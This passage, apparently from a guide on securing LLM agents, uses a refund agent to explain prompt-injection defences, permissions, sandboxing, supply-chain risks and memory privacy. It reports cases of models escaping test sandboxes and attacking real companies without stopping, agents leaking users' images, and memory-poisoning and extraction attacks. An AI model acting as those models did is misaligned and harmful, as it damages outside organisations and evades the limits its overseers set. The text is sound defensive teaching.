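Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. They counted 152 genuine attack successes against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES with its policies switched on. The test used a fixed attack, but the protection comes from the policies and should not depend on the attack's wording. Averaged over the four kinds of work, the unprotected agent completed about 84% of tasks and FIDES about 50%. The 8% improvement in the paper's summary compares FIDES with an ordinary agent under similar policies. In banking, completion fell from 98.8% to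 52.5%, partly because many of those tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy is designed to prevent. A stronger reasoning model did better. These figures come from a version of FIDES without the restricted answers, so they do not show how well that feature works.

FIDES leaves some of the same gaps as CaMeL, such as false content and information leaked through the order of actions. It also assumes that the agent's tool descriptions are trustworthy, an assumption a malicious supplier could exploit.

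*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six patterns meant to prevent untrusted text from triggering any consequential action once an agent has read it. In the strictest pattern, the model picks an action from a fixed menu and never sees the result. Another pattern fixes the sequence of tool calls before the agent reads anything, and a third gives each untrusted document to a separate model that can return only a restricted answer. The patterns make agents less general, and according to the paper, general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current models.

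Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, limits an agent to two of these three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, a person should supervise it or another reliable check should validate its actions. A builder can apply the rule in a few minutes, but following it doesn't guarantee safety. For example, an agent with no access to private data could still publish a stranger's false notice on a company's website.

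| Approach | What hostile text can still affect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Values inside a plan that is already fixed | Writing policies, and 77% of tasks completed instead of 84% |
| FIDES | Hidden values, and any short answers that the policy admits | About 50% of tasks completed instead of 84%, with GPT-4o |
| Design patterns | At most a choice among permitted answers, in the stricter patterns | The agent can do only the jobs its builder planned for |
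| Rule of Two | Anything the agent's two remaining properties allow | A person's time whenever the agent needs all three |

### A design for the refund agent

The refund agent has all three properties in Meta's rule because it reads strangers' email, opens customer records, and pays out money. A clerk could approve every payment, but most claims can follow a fixed plan, as in the earlier program, where the model sorts emails and ordinary code makes the payments. A customer's email can then supply details for the plan but can't change its steps.

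1. Ordinary software checks that the email really came from the address it claims, and finds the orders belonging to that address. It sends any mention of smoke, burning or injury to a clerk.
2. A reading model without tools fills in a form. It picks one of the customer's own orders, chooses a problem from a list such as "damaged", "late" or "other", and records whether the customer wants a refund.
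3. Ordinary code checks the order's date, its price, earlier refunds and the $200 cap. Anything marked "other" goes to a clerk.
4. The payment tool returns the price in the order record to the card that paid for the order. Neither the amount nor the destination can come from the email.
5. The reply uses a standard template, filled in from the order record.

The forged finance notice may still fool the reading model, but the form has no field for a $200 payment. Even on the worst day, one fraudster can no longer take the whole $25,000 cap, because each sender can get at most a refund of what they actually paid, once per order. The shop can check this without writing any attack emails. It replaces the reading model with a program that always gives the most harmful permitted answer, then sees what the code pays.

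Neither this design nor training prevents a false claim from succeeding. If a customer whose $38 kettle arrived intact writes that it came broken, the reading model correctly selects "damaged", and the code pays the claim. An honest customer's email would produce the same form, so no label or detector can tell the two apart. An injection could also force "damaged" on a real order, but the attacker would gain no more than by lying. Shops can use the same remedies they used before they had agents, such as asking for the item back, limiting claims per customer and having a clerk check a sample.

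The design also reduces the agent's autonomy. If 100 refunds a day fall outside the plan and each takes a clerk one minute, the clerk will spend an hour and forty minutes a day on them. An agent could prepare those cases and leave the payment to the clerk. If the agent also saves notes about customers, each note should keep the label of the email it came from. Otherwise, a sentence that could not cause a payment today might cause one next month, when the agent treats it as a trusted memory.

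## Limiting tools, credentials and outside components

The refund agent's fixed plan protects the shop only if each program in it can do its own job and nothing more. If the program that reads emails also held the shop's password for the payment company, a hostile attachment that took over that program could send money, bypassing the code that checks the $200 cap. The shop therefore has to restrict what every part of the system can reach, because any part may fail.

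### The permission matrix

A permission matrix lists each tool the agent can use, the data involved, whether the agent can read or change them, the limits, who has to approve, and when the permission expires. The software refuses anything the matrix doesn't list. The shop's matrix might look like this:

| Tool | Data | Read or write | Limit | Approval | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open email | The refunds inbox | Read | One message at a time, no other mailbox | None | When the case closes |
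| Look up order | The sender's own orders, without card numbers | Read | Ten searches per email | None | When the case closes |
| Pay refund | The order's price and original card | Write | $200 per refund, never more than the order's price in total, $2,500 an hour, $25,000 a day | Clerk above $50 | After one payment or five minutes |
| Send reply | The sender's address | Write | Standard template, no outside links or images | Clerk for any other wording | When the case closes |
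| Customer notes | Notes on the same customer | Read and write | Fixed fields, no free text | Clerk for any promise or exception | When the case closes |

Ordinary code should be able to enforce every entry. "Reasonable refunds only" would leave the decision to the model. The order lookup will probably take the most work, because many databases give a program access to all orders or none. In that case, someone has to write a small program between the model and the database that takes the sender's address from the mail check and returns only that customer's orders, whatever order number the model supplies.

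The expiry column is about credentials, the passwords and keys that let one program use another. An ordinary key works until someone cancels it. A thief who finds a copy of the shop's payment key in an old log file can contact the payment company directly, and the caps in the shop's own software won't apply. The shop should ask the payment company to enforce the same caps. To make copies in old logs useless, the shop can also use a credential that allows one refund and stops working after five minutes, counted from the clerk's approval if the refund needs one.

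### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its access rights for someone who lacks them. Suppose a customer asks the refund agent to confirm the delivery address on a neighbour's order. The customer can't open that order, but the agent can open every order, and it replies with the address. This requires no stolen password, because the agent already has permission to read the order. Microsoft notes that older software has the same problem, but that ordinary language is enough to confuse an agent.

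One remedy is to give the agent no more rights than the user it serves, so that a lookup succeeds only if both the agent and the user may see the record. This should be the upper limit, because a user may have far more access than the task requires. A manager who wants a summary of one contract may be able to delete the whole folder, but the agent only needs to read that contract. The rule can't govern refunds, because no customer has the right to send themselves the shop's money. The agent issues a refund on the shop's behalf, so the payment code has to decide whether the customer's claim justifies it.

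The agent also needs its own identity. If it works under a clerk's login, the records will show that the clerk paid 400 refunds, and the shop can't shut the agent out without shutting out the clerk. Shared logins cause trouble between companies too. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta’s AI Shopping Agent Reveals* reports that Amazon recently blocked Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from buying on its site. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' passwords. Meta replied that the passwords go into secure storage that the model never reads. Amazon's terms now require agents to identify themselves with a line of text in each web request, but any program can send or omit that line, so it is weak evidence of whether an agent sent the request.

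### Agent identity standards in 2026

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on the problem in February 2026 with a draft by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation. A Japanese summary of that post, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, lists the bad habits that worried NIST, including sharing personal logins with agents, using keys that last for months, and letting agents inherit all of a person's rights.

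NIST followed this in October with ten principles, in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that the principles treat each agent as an identity separate from the people it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave a record that it can't alter. NIST doesn't think any single measure stops a confused deputy, so it calls for combining a record of who delegated the task, least privilege, rules kept separate from the model's decisions, and access checks that always give the same answer to the same request.

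NIST acknowledges that existing standards do not yet fully meet all ten principles, but several already cover parts of them. OAuth 2.0 lets people give one application limited access to their account in another without sharing a password, and SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that others can verify. @IT also describes extensions to OAuth that suit agents. DPoP makes stolen credentials harder to use, and Rich Authorization Requests let a program request permission for something as narrow as "refund $38 on this order" instead of general access to payments.

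The engineers who maintain OAuth are still deciding how much of it has to change. *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) reported in October that the proposals were at different stages and that discussing one did not make it a standard. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) says that identifying agents was still a recurring challenge when the engineers met in San Francisco, and also raises the question of what it means for the people the agents act for. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes NIST's Ryan Galluzzo as saying that opinion is divided, with more people in favour of adapting the existing standards than replacing them.

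The shop doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Existing standards cover most of its agent's dealings with the shop's own systems and one payment company. But organisations still lack a widely adopted way to recognise each other's agents, which will affect the shop when a customer's AI assistant writes in to claim a refund.

### Sandboxing files, processes and network traffic

A sandbox limits a program from the outside, so the limits still apply when the program misbehaves. It usually controls three things:

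- Files: the program can open only a few folders and can change even fewer. The scaffold erases its working folder after each task.
- Processes: the program has no administrator rights, can't inspect other programs, and stops when it uses too much time or memory.
- Outgoing network traffic: the program can connect only to addresses on a short list, and the sandbox blocks all others.

Containers, a common type of sandbox, share the operating system of the computer they run on, so a flaw in that system may let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own operating system and is generally harder to escape, but it uses more computing power.

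The refund agent doesn't write or run code, but customers send it photographs and documents, and programs that open such files often have security flaws. The shop can open each attachment in a sandbox with no network connection or credentials. Malicious code in a photograph might still take over the program that opened it, but it couldn't reach customer records or send anything out.

The list of permitted addresses needs care, because a permitted service may have a route to the internet. According to SC Media, OpenAI's agents used an internal store of software packages to get to the internet before they reached Hugging Face in July 2026. Credentials should also stay outside the sandbox. A separate program can add the key to each approved request on its way out, so nothing inside the sandbox holds a key it could leak.

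### Tests that reached real companies

In the four Anthropic incidents mentioned earlier, models broke into real organisations' systems from test environments that should have had no internet access. Meta disclosed a similar breach in August 2026, and Google disclosed three in September. All three developers were working with Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, and the exercises had fictional targets. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed that one issue caused all of these breaches, and that the same tests also led to a breach that OpenAI disclosed.

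| Model | Disclosed | Consequence | Did the model stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | July | It copied one company's user data in bulk and deleted records | No |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July | Fifteen systems ran malicious software it had published, and it entered a security company's database | No |
| Internal Anthropic research model | July | It broke into one company's application | Yes, once it concluded that the target was real |
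| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | September | It broke into outside systems | Anthropic says it had been unable to abort the task |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | August | It gained access to an unnamed company's systems | Not disclosed |
| A Gemini model (Google) | September | It gained access to three companies' systems | Yes, according to Google |

Accounts of the Meta case differ in detail. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing* cites a report by The Information for the model's name and for the claim that it altered the company's internal environment. In the statement quoted there, Meta says only that the model exploited a flaw in a third-party service. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google had not announced its breaches earlier because it believed they had caused no harm.

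The incidents had ordinary causes. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left the internet connection on, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The instructions did not limit where the models could look. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says the company normally checks for such overlaps but missed this one. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, and neither account explains the difference.

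One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January and went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began looking for incidents only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and its first search missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected anything themselves.

Breaches were rare even with the connection open, which made them hard to find by watching the models. Anthropic's first search found six relevant runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one. Trying to open an outside web page from inside the environment would probably have exposed the fault in seconds. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation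 before every evaluation. It admits it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration itself. When it reviewed its internal tests, it found more misconfigured sandboxes that models had made use of, though none had led to a breach outside.

In its July report, Anthropic said that the models had attacked real systems because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation because it relied too heavily on the models' own statements. Anthropic now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It still believes that none of the attacks would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

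The shop could make a similar mistake with a test copy of its agent. If someone leaves the live payment key in the test settings, the agent will pay real refunds on invented claims, and telling the model that the payments are simulated will only make things worse. Before each round of tests, and again after any change to the live system, someone should try the following from inside the agent's environment:

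1. Open a web page that isn't on the permitted list.
2. Read a file that belongs to another program.
3. Look up an order that belongs to a different customer.
4. Use a credential that has expired.
5. From the test copy, refund one cent through the live payment company.

All five attempts should fail. The tester should also confirm that a permitted lookup works, because an agent with a broken network connection would pass the first test and probably several others.

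Isolation makes tests less realistic. Irregular argues that some evaluations need controlled internet access because real attackers use the internet. A simulated payment company might confirm every refund instantly, so the shop would miss the double payments that slow confirmations cause.

### Tools, plugins and skills from outside

The shop will want tools it didn't write, such as one that tracks parcels. A supplier may offer this as an MCP server, a program that provides tools through the Model Context Protocol. Suppliers also offer plugins, which add functions to an agent, and skills, which are packages of written instructions for a particular kind of task, sometimes with code.

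All of these can put text into the model's context. An MCP server supplies a plain-language description of each tool, and the scaffold normally gives the model every description so it can choose a tool. Suppose the parcel tracker's description is "Returns the delivery status of a parcel", and a later version adds an instruction to include the customer's full order history in each query. The tracker's code hasn't changed, so a scan for malicious code finds nothing, but the model may start sending customers' records to the supplier. A hostile description can also affect tools from other suppliers. Microsoft's taxonomy includes the case of a malicious server that overrides the behaviour of trusted ones.

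The refund agent's fixed plan gives some protection here. Ordinary code calls the tracker, and the reading model has no tools, so its prompt doesn't need to include the description. An agent that chooses its own tools doesn't have this protection.

OpenClaw, an open-source framework for building agents, shows how quickly such problems can accumulate. According to Microsoft, OpenClaw launched in January 2026, and a security audit soon afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities. One of them let an attacker run code on a user's machine after a single click. Within a week, more than 1,800 installations were exposing keys and other credentials. The marketplace for OpenClaw skills contained 336 malicious plugins, some of which posed as trading bots and stole credentials. Microsoft also counts 99 published vulnerabilities in MCP-related software during 2025.

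Microsoft appears to be repeating other people's counts, and it doesn't give the size of the marketplace, so the share of plugins that were malicious is unknown. The count of published vulnerabilities is also hard to interpret, because it rises when more people look for them. The figures are still a good reason not to install a plugin just because it is popular, since OpenClaw itself had more than 336,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub.

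Attackers have also exploited the configuration files that tell coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor how to behave in a project. SC Media, drawing on a review by OWASP, describes two waves of self-spreading malware that used this method in May and June 2026. The first compromised more than 170 software packages, and the attackers stole limited credential material from two OpenAI employees' devices. A team that reviews its code but not these configuration files would remain exposed to this kind of attack.

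Microsoft recommends treating every outside component as part of the software supply chain. For the shop, this means four checks:

1. Inventory: list every plugin, MCP server, skill, prompt template and tool description, along with its supplier and the person at the shop who approved it.
2. Provenance: before installing a component, verify the digital signature that shows who published it. A valid signature doesn't show that the publisher is honest, so someone should also read the descriptions and look for hidden instructions.
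3. Pinned versions: keep using the exact version that the shop approved until someone approves another.
4. Changed descriptions: have the scaffold compare each description with the approved text every time it loads, and switch the tool off if even one word differs.

Anyone examining a new component should do so in a sandbox without credentials. The security company that Mythos 5 broke into exposed its credentials because its scanner installed the malicious package to inspect it.

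Pinning has two weaknesses. A pinned component doesn't receive security fixes, so someone has to follow the supplier's announcements. And if the parcel tracker runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can change what the tracker does with the data without changing its description. In that case, the shop's best protection is to send the tracker only a parcel number.

### The cost, and what permissions cannot stop

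These limits take work to maintain. If the shop uses eight outside tools and each description changes once a month, someone has to review 96 changes a year, which takes 32 hours at twenty minutes each. The limits also turn away genuine customers. Suppose 60 emails a day come from an address that doesn't match the order, perhaps because the customer's partner placed it. The lookup tool will find nothing, so a clerk will have to handle those emails, which takes two hours a day at two minutes each.

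If the clerk could approve exceptions with a button, frequent requests would bring back the problem of careless approvals. NIST compares this problem to fatigue with repeated login prompts, according to @IT. One alternative NIST mentions is a "flight plan", a range of actions that someone approves in advance. Software stops the agent if it leaves that range. The shop's matrix works in much the same way, as long as the shop changes the matrix itself when exceptions become common.

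Permissions also can't prevent an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. Suppose a new version of the model starts marking ordinary delivery questions as damage claims. Each refund goes to the right card, for the right price, on a real order, and nearly all are under $50. Rules that examine several actions together might catch the pattern, but the matrix checks one action at a time, so only its caps would limit the loss. After the 400 genuine refunds, the daily cap leaves room for another 225 at $40 each, so the shop could lose $9,000 before the refunds stopped. Lowering the cap to $17,000 would reduce the loss to $1,000, but it would also make genuine customers wait whenever claims ran more than about 6% above normal.

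## Protecting personal data and the agent's memory

An agent can also misuse data that it has permission to read, even when nobody has broken in. Suppose a customer writes that she is claiming late because she was in hospital when her kettle arrived. Her claim falls outside the shop's fixed plan, so an agent prepares the case for a clerk. It asks the parcel company to confirm the delivery date and mentions the hospital stay in its message. The agent was allowed to read the email and contact the company, but the customer disclosed her hospital stay to explain her late claim, and the agent passed it on for a different purpose.

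### When sharing is appropriate

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in a 2004 law review article, covers such cases. It describes any transfer of personal information by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the condition under which it is shared. A transfer is proper if all five fit the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. The table compares the agent's message with one it could have sent.

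| | Proper message | Improper message |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "When did you deliver parcel 4471?" | "When did you deliver parcel 4471? The customer was in hospital that week." |
| Sender | The shop's agent | The shop's agent |
| Recipient | The parcel company | The parcel company |
| Subject | The customer | The customer |
| Type of information | A parcel number | A parcel number and a hospital stay |
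| Condition | The company needs the number to find the parcel | The customer mentioned her stay only to explain a late claim |

The hospital stay would be appropriate to mention in a message to the clerk who decides late claims, but a filter that removed every mention of illness would hide it from the clerk, who needs it. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) contrasts judging whether information suits its recipient with the simpler approach of dividing it into public and private.

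### Where personal data can escape

The refund agent could expose a customer's data at five points:

- Input: the agent reads more than the task needs, such as a whole email history when it only has to check one delivery date.
- Tool calls: the agent puts personal details into a request to an outside service. Syed and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends them to another company's search service.
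- Memory: the agent saves the hospital stay and recalls it in a later case, perhaps someone else's.
- Output: the agent's reply includes details that the recipient shouldn't see.
- Messages between agents: one agent passes the full case to another that needs only the order number.

Narrow instructions only partly close these routes. *GapLeak* (2026) distinguishes between the data an agent is allowed to use and the data it can reach. When agents lacked information for a task, they turned to sources they weren't allowed to use, and a manipulated website could then get them to disclose what they had collected. Instructions based on least privilege reduced the leaks but did not eliminate them, and the agents completed fewer tasks. The shop's restricted order lookup gives better protection.

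On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had leaked ChatGPT users' images. The company had found 53 cases in which agents posted users' images to image-hosting sites (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*). The links were unlisted, but the sites were public. The images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train models on their data. OpenAI had got most of the images taken down and was still working on the rest.

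OpenAI removes names, contact details and metadata before it uses material from ChatGPT users. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that the images then became available to agents in OpenAI's research environment, which sent them outside that environment while carrying out tasks. OpenAI would not say whether any of the images showed real people. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) reports that the company also couldn't warn the users, because its technical approach and privacy policy prevented it from linking the images to them. Removing names is weak protection for a photograph, since a face or a letter in the picture can identify someone.

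The shop's customers are probably safe from this leak. According to Mills, OpenAI excludes business data from training unless an administrator opts in, so the shop should check that nobody has changed the setting.

### How often agents leak

In *AgentDAM*, Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents use only the personal data a task requires when nobody is trying to trick them. They wrote 246 tasks for working copies of a shopping site, a discussion forum and a site where programmers share code. Each agent received an instruction and a private document, such as a chat or an email thread, that held both useful and irrelevant information. In one task, the agent had to comment on a colleague's code, and the chat also mentioned someone's upcoming absence. A language model checked every action for the irrelevant information.

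The researchers repeated the tests with a privacy instruction, in which they warned the agent that the document might contain information it shouldn't use, listed the sensitive categories and gave worked examples.

| Model | Leak rate | Leak rate with privacy instruction | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.2% | 8.5% | 45.5% | 41.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.9% | 17.9% | 34.1% | 32.1% |
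| GPT-4 Turbo | 25.2% | 10.6% | 48.0% | 42.3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 11.8% | 7.7% | 33.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.8% | 6.1% | 40.2% | 38.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.8% | 6.5% | 35.0% | 30.9% |

The instruction lowered task success by about two to six percentage points, mostly because agents refused harmless work. These models date from 2024, so their leak rates are a poor guide to current models.

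Agents leaked most when they had to write long texts, and the instruction helped much more with some kinds of text than with others. At least one model leaked in 89 of the 96 tasks that involved writing a forum post without the instruction, and in 18 with it. For messages sent through a shop's contact form, the figure fell only from 22 to 16 out of 42. The refund agent's correspondence is more like those messages than like forum posts, which is another reason to use templates.

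Zharmagambetov and colleagues also conclude that asking a model whether it should share something overstates how well it protects privacy in practice. Their comparison appears to contain an error, because the privacy scores it gives for the working agents are identical to the task success rates in the main results. If we use the privacy scores from the main results instead, GPT-4o protected the data 91.5% of the time when asked and 63.8% when acting, but both Llama models did better when acting than when asked. The shop should still test what its agent does, since the agent's answers can overstate or understate how well it protects privacy.

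Persistent memory makes the problem harder because the agent has more to disclose. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) uses ten fictional people with an average of 147 personal facts each. A model is given all of one person's facts and asked to write messages for around 45 purposes, such as asking a financial adviser for advice or booking a medical examination. Income is appropriate to share with the adviser but not the doctor, while the opposite is true of mild hypertension.

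Each model wrote every message five times, and a sensitive fact counted as leaked if any of the five versions revealed it to the wrong recipient. GPT-4o leaked the smallest share of sensitive facts, 14.8%, but included only 43.9% of the facts its messages needed. GPT-5 leaked 25.1% and included 56.6% of the needed facts. Qwen-3 32B leaked the most, 69.1%.

These rates are high partly because one disclosure is enough to count. If the chance of revealing a fact in one message is p, the chance of revealing it at least once in n independent messages is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, the chance is about 33% after 40 messages. GPT-5's measured rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and reached 25.1% only with five attempts at each task. A shop that tests each reply once would miss most of these disclosures.

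Privacy instructions did not solve the problem in *CIMemories*, because the models tended to share everything or nothing. *AgentDAM* gave each agent one task and a few facts irrelevant to it, whereas in *CIMemories* the same fact is appropriate to share with one recipient but not with another. The models usually recognised the right subject, such as health or money, but not which details the recipient needed.

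GPT-5, also one of the models tested, decided which facts were appropriate to disclose by imitating people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy. Real people might judge some of these disclosures differently, but Mireshghallah and colleagues counted only cases in which all three attitudes led to the same answer, so the violations should at least be fairly clear.

Training can improve a model's judgement about what to share. In *It Takes Two* (2026), the share of sensitive facts that a small model revealed over 48 *CIMemories* tasks fell from about 26% to less than 5% after such training. Training for other purposes can have the opposite effect. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be helpful may add stored details where they don't belong, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application. If a supplier fine-tunes the shop's model for friendlier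 replies, the shop should repeat its privacy tests afterwards.

### How an agent writes and retrieves memories

The fictional people's facts were all in the context, but a shop with thousands of customers has to select what the model sees. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, describe a common arrangement, which works like this for the cracked kettle:

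1. When the case closes, the scaffold saves the customer's own words, a list of key facts or a one-sentence summary.
2. Another program turns the saved text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. When a new email arrives, the program makes an embedding of that too and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity, u·v / (|u||v|), which is close to 1 when two embeddings, u and v, point in nearly the same direction.
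4. The scaffold copies the k closest memories into the context, where k is a number that the builder chooses.

A memory can be similar to a request without the agent having permission to use it for that request. If two customers report cracked kettles, the memory most similar to one customer's email may be the other customer's case, including her address.

The model may also save guesses. In a small experiment, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) gave models three facts about a fictional person and had them update a stored profile over eight conversations. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 ended up with more than 120 inferred attributes. The experiment covered only two fictional people, and its instructions required the models to keep earlier entries, so some growth was inevitable. However, under the same instructions, two smaller models dropped most of their entries from one round to the next. A shop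 could therefore store many guesses about a customer who had only reported a broken kettle.

### Extracting other people's records

An attacker who can talk to an agent may be able to get it to repeat its memories. Chen and colleagues hid random codes in the earlier conversations of 500 chat histories, then tried to recover them by asking for the code directly, asking what the agent remembered about the user, and posing as a developer requesting a data dump. The attacker could send questions but could not open or edit the memory store.

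When the agent stored customers' exact words, the attacks recovered 73% of the codes from Gemma 3 12B and 70% from GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini never revealed a code when the attacker posed as a developer, but it did in response to ordinary questions. Retrieving more memories helped both the user and the attacker. As the number of memories retrieved rose from one to six, Gemma's correct answers to questions about the user increased from 46% to 66%, and the share of codes recovered increased from 47% to about 90%.

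Storing only key facts reduced the recovery rate to 29% for Gemma and 28% for GPT-4o-mini, while the share of correct answers fell by about five percentage points. These recovery rates probably overstate the benefit for the shop, because a summary of key facts is likely to leave out a random code but may well keep something useful like a home address.

The experiment also assumes that the attacker's questions can retrieve the victim's memories. At the shop, this can happen if all customers' notes are kept in one memory store and the scaffold searches it by similarity. If the scaffold opens only the notes belonging to the sender's verified address, the model will have no other customers' notes to reveal, however often a stranger asks.

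### Poisoning the memory

To poison an agent's memory, as with the false promise about late returns, an attacker needs a way to write to it. If the agent saves notes about what customers tell it, the attacker may need only an email address.

In AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, hostile records lay unused until a trigger phrase in a request caused the agent to retrieve them. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average against three agents, with less than 0.1% of the stored records poisoned. The attacker needed a way to add records, and designed the trigger using access to the program that makes the embeddings. A fraudster who can only email the shop has less access, but would need to plant only 36 notes to poison 0.1% of the agent's 36,000.

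A false note may also last a long time. In *The Personalization Mirage*, the five models whose profiles grew fastest removed 0.4% to 5% of their entries per round. At those rates, 60% to 96% of false notes would survive ten rounds. The experiment did not involve an attack, but it suggests that the shop shouldn't rely on the model to clean up its own memory.

### Safeguards for stored memories

The shop's permission matrix already limits notes to fixed fields about the same customer. The table compares that and other safeguards.

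| Safeguard | What it does at the shop | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting less | Notes have fields for the order, problem and outcome, so there is nowhere to save a hospital stay | The facts that remain may reach the wrong person | Customers sometimes have to explain themselves again |
| Separate store for each customer | A search can return only the sender's own notes | The agent may send her details to an outsider | The agent cannot learn from other customers' cases |
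| Expiry | The scaffold deletes notes after 90 days | Recent notes may leak or be false | The agent forgets older claims |
| Source labels | Each note records whether a customer or a member of staff supplied it | The label does nothing unless code acts on it | More programming |
| Review of writes | A clerk approves a note before the scaffold saves it | The clerk may approve a false one | Staff time |

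Separate stores are the most valuable protection against extraction because ordinary code can enforce them. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, excludes the design in which all users share one agent from part of its analysis, because every user can see everything in it. In the other designs, private details attached to a task reached a user who shouldn't have seen them in 15.1% of cases on average. Those designs include shared memory, so separating the agents is not enough if they still write to a common store.

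Keeping customers' notes separate can hide fraud by one person posing as several customers. An agent that sees only one customer's notes won't detect the same photograph of a broken kettle in five claims. The shop can have an ordinary program compare the photographs and alert a clerk, without showing the agent other customers' cases.

Deleting old notes and storing less in each one limits what a leak can expose. If the shop's agent saved one note for each of 400 daily refunds, it would have 146,000 notes after a year, but only 36,000 if each were deleted after 90 days. Neither measure offers much protection against a false promise in a recent note, which needs a source label or a review. At fifteen seconds per note, a clerk would need an hour and forty minutes a day to review all 400. If only 20 of them recorded a promise or an exception, reviewing just those would take five minutes.

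### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for publishing results based on many people's data. Take any two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's records. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one person's records can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%. Someone who sees the result can therefore learn very little about that person, whatever else they know.

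This works well for statistics. Suppose the shop wants to tell its kettle supplier how many customers reported cracks last month. If each customer counts once, the shop can add random noise that typically changes the total by about ten. A total of 212 might become 205, which is accurate enough for the supplier and hides whether any particular customer complained. Each further release weakens the protection, because the ε values add up.

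Differential privacy is poorly suited to recalling one customer's order, because the right answer depends on her record. Suppose the agent correctly answers "kettle" 95% of the time when she ordered a kettle. With ε at 0.1, it would also have to answer "kettle" at least 86% of the time if she had ordered a heater. A larger ε would allow better answers but give up the protection. For individual orders, the shop needs access control, which determines who may receive an exact answer. Differential privacy is more useful if a supplier fine-tunes a model on the shop's records, because it can limit how much the model learns from any one customer.

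### What data protection law demands

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the agent's notes as it does to any other record about an identifiable person. Three of its demands matter most for memory:

- Purpose: the shop must collect personal data for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. It may hold only what those purposes need, for no longer than they need it. Notes about refunds are not a free source of material for advertising.
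- Access: a customer can ask for a copy of the data about her, and for its purposes, its recipients and how long the shop expects to keep it. That includes the agent's guesses about her.
- Erasure: she can have her data deleted in several situations, for example when the shop no longer needs it. The shop may keep what another law requires, such as payment records for tax.

The shop normally has one month to respond to a request. If it has passed the data to others, it must usually tell them if it erases the data. The agent's memory therefore has to be searchable by person, which is easy when each customer's data is stored separately and difficult when one summary covers several customers.

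The shop also has to tell customers how it uses their data. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), Europe's top court ruled in 2025 that this duty lies with the company that collects the data. Customers send their emails to the shop, so the shop should not rely on the model's developer to tell them. If the developer's staff or contractors may read those emails, the shop's privacy notice should mention it.

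### Why deleting a conversation may not delete the data

Suppose the customer who was in hospital asks the shop to erase her data, and a clerk deletes her email. Her hospital stay may still be recorded in the agent's note, in a summary of several cases, in the embeddings made from both, in the scaffold's logs, in backups and in the model developer's own records. Each copy has a different owner and often a different expiry date.

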